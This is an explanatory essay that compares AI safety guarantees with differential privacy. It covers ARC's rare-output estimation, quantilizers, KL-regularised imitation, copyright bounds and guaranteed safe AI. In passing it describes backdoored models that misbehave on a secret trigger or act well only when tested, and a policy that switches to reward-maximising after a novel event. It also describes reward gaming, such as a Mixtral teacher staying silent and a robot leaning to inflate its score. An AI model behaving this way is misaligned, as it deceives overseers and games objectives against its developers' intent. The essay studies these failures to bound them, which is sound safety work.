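ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose a program labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and developers want to train the model until catastrophes are extremely rare. Testing random inputs hardly helps, because a million tests will probably miss something that happens once in a billion. But suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of all three is 10^−18.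 About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10^18.

Two projects from 2024 worked on parts of this problem. ARC studied backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. It formalised the problem as a game with exact rules between someone who plants a backdoor and someone who tries to detect it. The other project estimated the probability of rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that use a model's internal workings beat simple sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically.

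In 2025 ARC organised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights, there should be an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves. Given the explanation, the estimator should predict the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. For a tolerance t, it may take about as long as running the network 1/t² times, and its error must satisfy

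average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ t² × variance of the output.

Suppose a network outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.25. With t = 0.1, the estimator is allowed as much time as 100 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05, which is the error expected from 100 random samples.

As stated, the conjecture could be met trivially by an explanation that contains the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to work on randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that a short explanation can't list every answer. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the first 100 tests all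 give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator keeps 0 as the estimate for the untested inputs, which gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect more. This requirement is meant to help catch a model that behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere.

The principle is much closer to differential privacy than the ELK report was. Its scope is explicit and includes every setting of the weights, and its error is measurable. But ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so two researchers could disagree about whether an estimator qualifies. Matching sampling also would not be enough to rule out disasters. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion and the estimator may take as long as a million runs, the formula allows a typical error of about 32 in a billion, so an estimator that always returned zero would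 pass. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

ARC has proved results for networks with random weights, the state in which training starts. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, that calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For a network with n units per layer, the method reaches the same error as sampling in about 1/n of the time, if n is large enough. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer on real hardware because ARC had not optimised the code. It also estimated some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar effort,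 with an error below 30%.

These results are averages over random weights, whereas the worst case concerns weights that training has shaped, perhaps into a model that hides its intentions. ARC's method does not yet work for trained networks. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a directory of alignment research, nevertheless lists this work's target as the "Worst Case" and estimates that one to ten people work on it full time.

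*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in 2026, describes the remaining problems. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone could disguise a network's weights in this way, no practical method could recover their structure from the finished model. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training, but it does not yet fully understand how to do this in any non-trivial example.

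The overview also covers ARC's hope of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as when a video shows a diamond in the vault because someone has tampered with the camera. The researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".

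## Alignment proposals that state a bound

Some alignment researchers have started from an inequality instead of a description of how a system might fail. One of the simplest proposals is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI system whose task is to win money on the stock market. The system might cause a market crash, because its goal doesn't include avoiding one. If it always takes the highest-scoring action, it will do harm whenever a harmful action scores best.

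### The quantilizer

A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar way of behaving. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Keep the best ones, up to a total base probability of q, such as 1%.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

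At q = 1 this is pure imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer always takes the best action that the base distribution allows.

The guarantee follows from a fact that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Let B(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so step 3 divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The other actions get zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, which may be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

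E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)c(a) = (1/q) · E_B[c].

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designers don't have to know what the possible harms are, because the bound holds for all of them, including ones they never considered.

Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of making a trade that crashes the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes such a trade with probability at most one in 10,000. It reaches this limit if every market-crashing trade is in the top 1% by score, which could happen if crashes are profitable. A system that maximises the score would always make a market-crashing trade if one scored highest.

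If a rule takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the rule's expected cost could then exceed the quantilizer's bound. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score among the rules that respect this limit. The post also criticises the common compromise of maximising the score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. A system that does this tends to settle on a single action, whose base probability may be almost zero if there are very many possible actions.

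### The same inequality as differential privacy

The definition of differential privacy with δ = 0 can be written in the same form. For any quantity f that is never negative,

E[f(M(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[f(M(D′))].

The derivation is also the same, with outputs in place of actions. The factor 1/q corresponds to e^ε, so q = 0.01 gives ε = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and q = 0.1 gives ε = ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

The quantilizer's bound works in only one direction, while the differential privacy bound works in both because D and D′ can be swapped. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer never takes most of the actions in the base distribution, and some of these may have had benefits that the score ignores. For example, a human trader might occasionally report a fraud, which earns nothing, while a quantilizer might never do so. Carey shows that if such unmeasured benefits can be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

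The two bounds also differ in what they compare against. Differential privacy compares an analysis with the same analysis run without Jessie's record, and it doesn't require that second analysis to be harmless. The quantilizer's bound is useful only if the base distribution is already very safe, because it allows up to 100 times the base distribution's risk. Showing with 95% confidence that traders cause a crash less than once in a million trades would require observing about three million trades without a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, but then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

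The bound also grows when a quantilizer acts repeatedly. Suppose a crash requires three unusual trades in a row, and a human trader would make each with probability 1%, so all three with probability one in a million. If each of these trades has the top score at its step, a quantilizer that chooses trades one at a time with q = 0.01 makes all three with certainty. The three limits of 100 multiply to a million, just as three computations at ε = 4.6 compose to ε = 13.8.

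One remedy is to quantilize once over whole sequences of trades, which keeps the factor at 100 and the risk of a crash below one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives such a method for environments with a finite number of states and shows that a computer can find the strategy efficiently. But the system then gains much less from each decision. If it spreads a total factor of 100 evenly over 1,000 trades, it can discard only the worst 0.5% of its options each time, which is close to imitation.

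Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. The system that maximised this score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee for only one of those two, a pinball game. Carey's quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

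A quantilizer is easy to approximate if drawing actions from the base distribution takes little compute. A program can draw 100 actions and take the one with the best score. Because it can only take an action it has drawn, the probability of taking any given action is at most 100 times its base probability, so the guarantee for q = 0.01 still holds. Training an AI system to behave this way by itself is harder, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making a system optimise less strongly adds enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of the system's planning. The paper is more favourable to training that limits how far ahead a system plans, since this need not hurt its performance over shorter periods.

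### Staying close to an imitator

An obvious candidate for the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. Developers of language models already use one in a similar way. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(new model's probability / original model's probability)

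over the new model's outputs. The unit is the nat.

A bound on KL divergence limits an average over actions, so it is weaker than the quantilizer's bound on each action's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. A system that only has to keep its KL divergence below 4.6 nats can take that action about 38% of the time, if it otherwise behaves like the base distribution.

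In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out a further problem: the limit is on the system's distance from the imitator, not from the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never email a company's passwords to a stranger, but the imitator has seen too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A system that always sends the email is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, but infinitely far from the person. An imitator trained to expect what people do may still give some probability to things they never do.

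Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data hardly helps with this problem for an ideal imitator, one that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that behaves like a person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves like a person until some event happens for the first time, and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs agree on all past data, so that data cannot distinguish them, however much of it there is.

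If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the ideal imitator gives the second program about a millionth of the weight of the first. Once the event happens, the system can switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. It incurs almost no further penalty after that, because the imitator now assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing. More data rules out some triggering events, but simple events that have never happened before remain available as triggers for an extremely long time. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

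They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. The model played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, its total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and a program that rated the replies gave each silence a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences, after which the original model assigned a higher probability to further silence.

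A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and even with that budget the teacher often stayed silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer. Another language model compared transcripts and picked the original model over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

The experiment supports the claim that a system can easily shift an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. The proof also depends on reward-maximising strategies being simple, which the experiment doesn't test, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the models were too weak to show the full effect. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a better imitator is automatically a safe base distribution.

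Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance as an alternative to KL divergence and found it much worse. A 1% limit on total variation distance would let a system carry out the highest-scoring plan 1% of the time, even if a person would never carry out that plan. Dwork and colleagues had rejected the same measure because it allows the "lottery" that publishes a few people's records.

One proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. If the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person's own probability of taking it. A system that stays close to the imitator is therefore at least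 as close to the person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. An earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time.

This repairs the argument in theory, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator with a practical amount of computing power. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation could be missing from all the models. The method would also limit how far a system could surpass people.

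### Near access-freeness and copyright

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies an inequality of the same form as differential privacy's to copyright, which makes it a useful test of how well that form carries over to other problems. In US law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write identical poems do not infringe each other's copyright.

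Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model p with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work C. In its strictest version, near access-freeness requires that for every prompt x, every protected work C and every set E of outputs,

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x).

If the safe model would by accident produce an output substantially similar to C with probability one in a billion, a model with k = 3 does so with probability at most eight in a billion. The factor 2^k corresponds to e^ε in differential privacy, so k = 3 is equivalent to an ε of about 2.1.

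One way to meet the definition is to split the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every output, the method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they total 100%. Suppose each half contains one song lyric, and each model repeats its lyric half the time.

| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Combined model |
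|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lyric | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second lyric | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never produces either lyric. It makes no output more than twice as likely as either original model does, so k = 1. The method adds no noise. If the two original models mostly agree, the combined model is about as good as they are.

Vyas and colleagues explain that near access-freeness protects less than differential privacy because copyright is narrower than privacy. Copyright covers how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, whereas revealing a patient's diagnosis violates privacy in any wording. Near access-freeness also limits only a model's outputs, so a model that stored its whole training set in its weights could still satisfy it while violating differential privacy.

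*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. The definition of near access-freeness covers only a single prompt that doesn't depend on the training data. It guarantees nothing when a user sends many prompts, or when a single prompt is based on a work's ideas, which copyright lets anyone use.

Suppose someone asks a model to continue a 100-word poem one word at a time, adding each answer to the next prompt. If the safe model gives the correct word with probability 25% each time, a model with k = 2 may give it every time, since 2² × 25% = 100%. After 100 prompts, the user has the whole poem, which the safe model would have produced with probability one in 2^200. Each answer satisfies the definition, but the allowed factor of 2² multiplies across answers. Differential privacy avoids this because its guarantee covers the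 trained model itself, so any number of prompts counts as post-processing.

The definition also depends on knowing where each work appears. If a famous lyric is in both halves of the data, both models may have memorised it, in which case taking the smaller of their two probabilities doesn't remove it. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or grouping related works, and extend the method to works that appear a limited number of times, but they expect any such grouping or removal to be approximate. The definition leaves out fair use, which permits some copying, so it is stricter than the law in that respect. Vyas and colleagues also say it is an open question whether courts would accept their comparison with a safe model.

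### Guaranteed safe AI

Quantilizers and near access-freeness promise only that a system is not much worse than something else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for a direct guarantee about an AI system's effects. They have three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
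- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

For example, a warehouse robot might move at 3 metres per second. In the world model, the robot can stop within one second, over 1.5 metres, and people walk at no more than 2 metres per second. Under the specification, the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. While the robot brakes, a person could walk 2 metres towards it, so it must start braking when anyone comes within 3.5 metres. The verifier proves that the control program always does so.

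The proof no longer applies if the world model is wrong. On a wet floor, the robot might need two seconds and 3 metres to stop. A person could walk 4 metres in that time, so braking from 3.5 metres away would be far too late.

Like a privacy method, a world model can't be judged by its average performance, because a good average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a robot works on a floor that is dry 99.9% of the time. Its world model may predict stopping distance almost perfectly on average, yet every collision may happen in the remaining 0.1%. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. Errors can also enter through the system's sensors, memory, planning or controls, and later updates can make them permanent.

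One reply is that the world model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says it must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but its level of detail can depend on the task. Where the facts are uncertain, the model should make cautious assumptions if feasible. The warehouse model could assume that the floor is always wet and that people may run at 6 metres per second. The robot would then have to brake whenever anyone came within 15 metres, which would make it safe but nearly useless in a busy warehouse. Privacy researchers face the same tradeoff when they cap incomes, because a cap high enough for a billionaire requires far more noise.

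Another reply is to have AI systems learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that a system build a simplified symbolic model as it gains experience, measure how far that model differs from the system's detailed predictions, and correct itself when it departs from the specification. The paper cites results for parts of this plan but presents the whole as a vision. Measuring errors during operation also helps only if people can survive the first serious error.

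These replies are convincing for machines whose surroundings obey known physical limits. They are much weaker for an AI system that advises a government or writes messages to millions of people, because nobody knows a cautious upper limit on what people might do in response. The specification is just as difficult to write. In the vault example from the ELK report, it would have to refer to the diamond itself, since a thief could satisfy one that mentioned only the camera image by faking the video.

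Differential privacy needs almost no world model because it limits only the extra harm from including one person's data, however the output is used. The quantilizer's bound avoids a world model in the same way, as long as there is good reason to believe that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average.

### Proofs written by AI

In 2024 the verifier also looked like a serious obstacle, because proving ordinary software correct took experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years. The situation changed in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a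 billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover 239 test programs. They show that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. This is a worst-case guarantee over far more inputs than anyone could test.

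This example has all three components of guaranteed safe AI. The verifier is the program that checks the proofs, the specification is that the test program must not crash, and the world model describes a RISC-V processor, a fairly simple design, running Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common, and notes that their instructions are notably harder to model. This proof covers the finished machine code, so it doesn't have to assume that the compiler, which translates the programmer's code, is free of bugs.

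But engineers designed processors and wrote manuals for them, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. A library that decodes photographs could never crash and still get every colour wrong. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, warns that verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the photograph example supports their claim.

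AI can do a lot in mathematics once someone has stated exactly what to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

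Differential privacy also has a short statement to prove, so it should benefit directly if proofs become easier to produce. A proof about the code itself could have caught the clipping error that made one program's noise 4,096 times too small. For a quantilizer, an AI system could prove that a program samples correctly from the top 1%, but not that the base distribution is safe. For an AI system that acts freely in the world, easier proofs remove one of the three obstacles, but people still have to supply an adequate world model and state what counts as harm.
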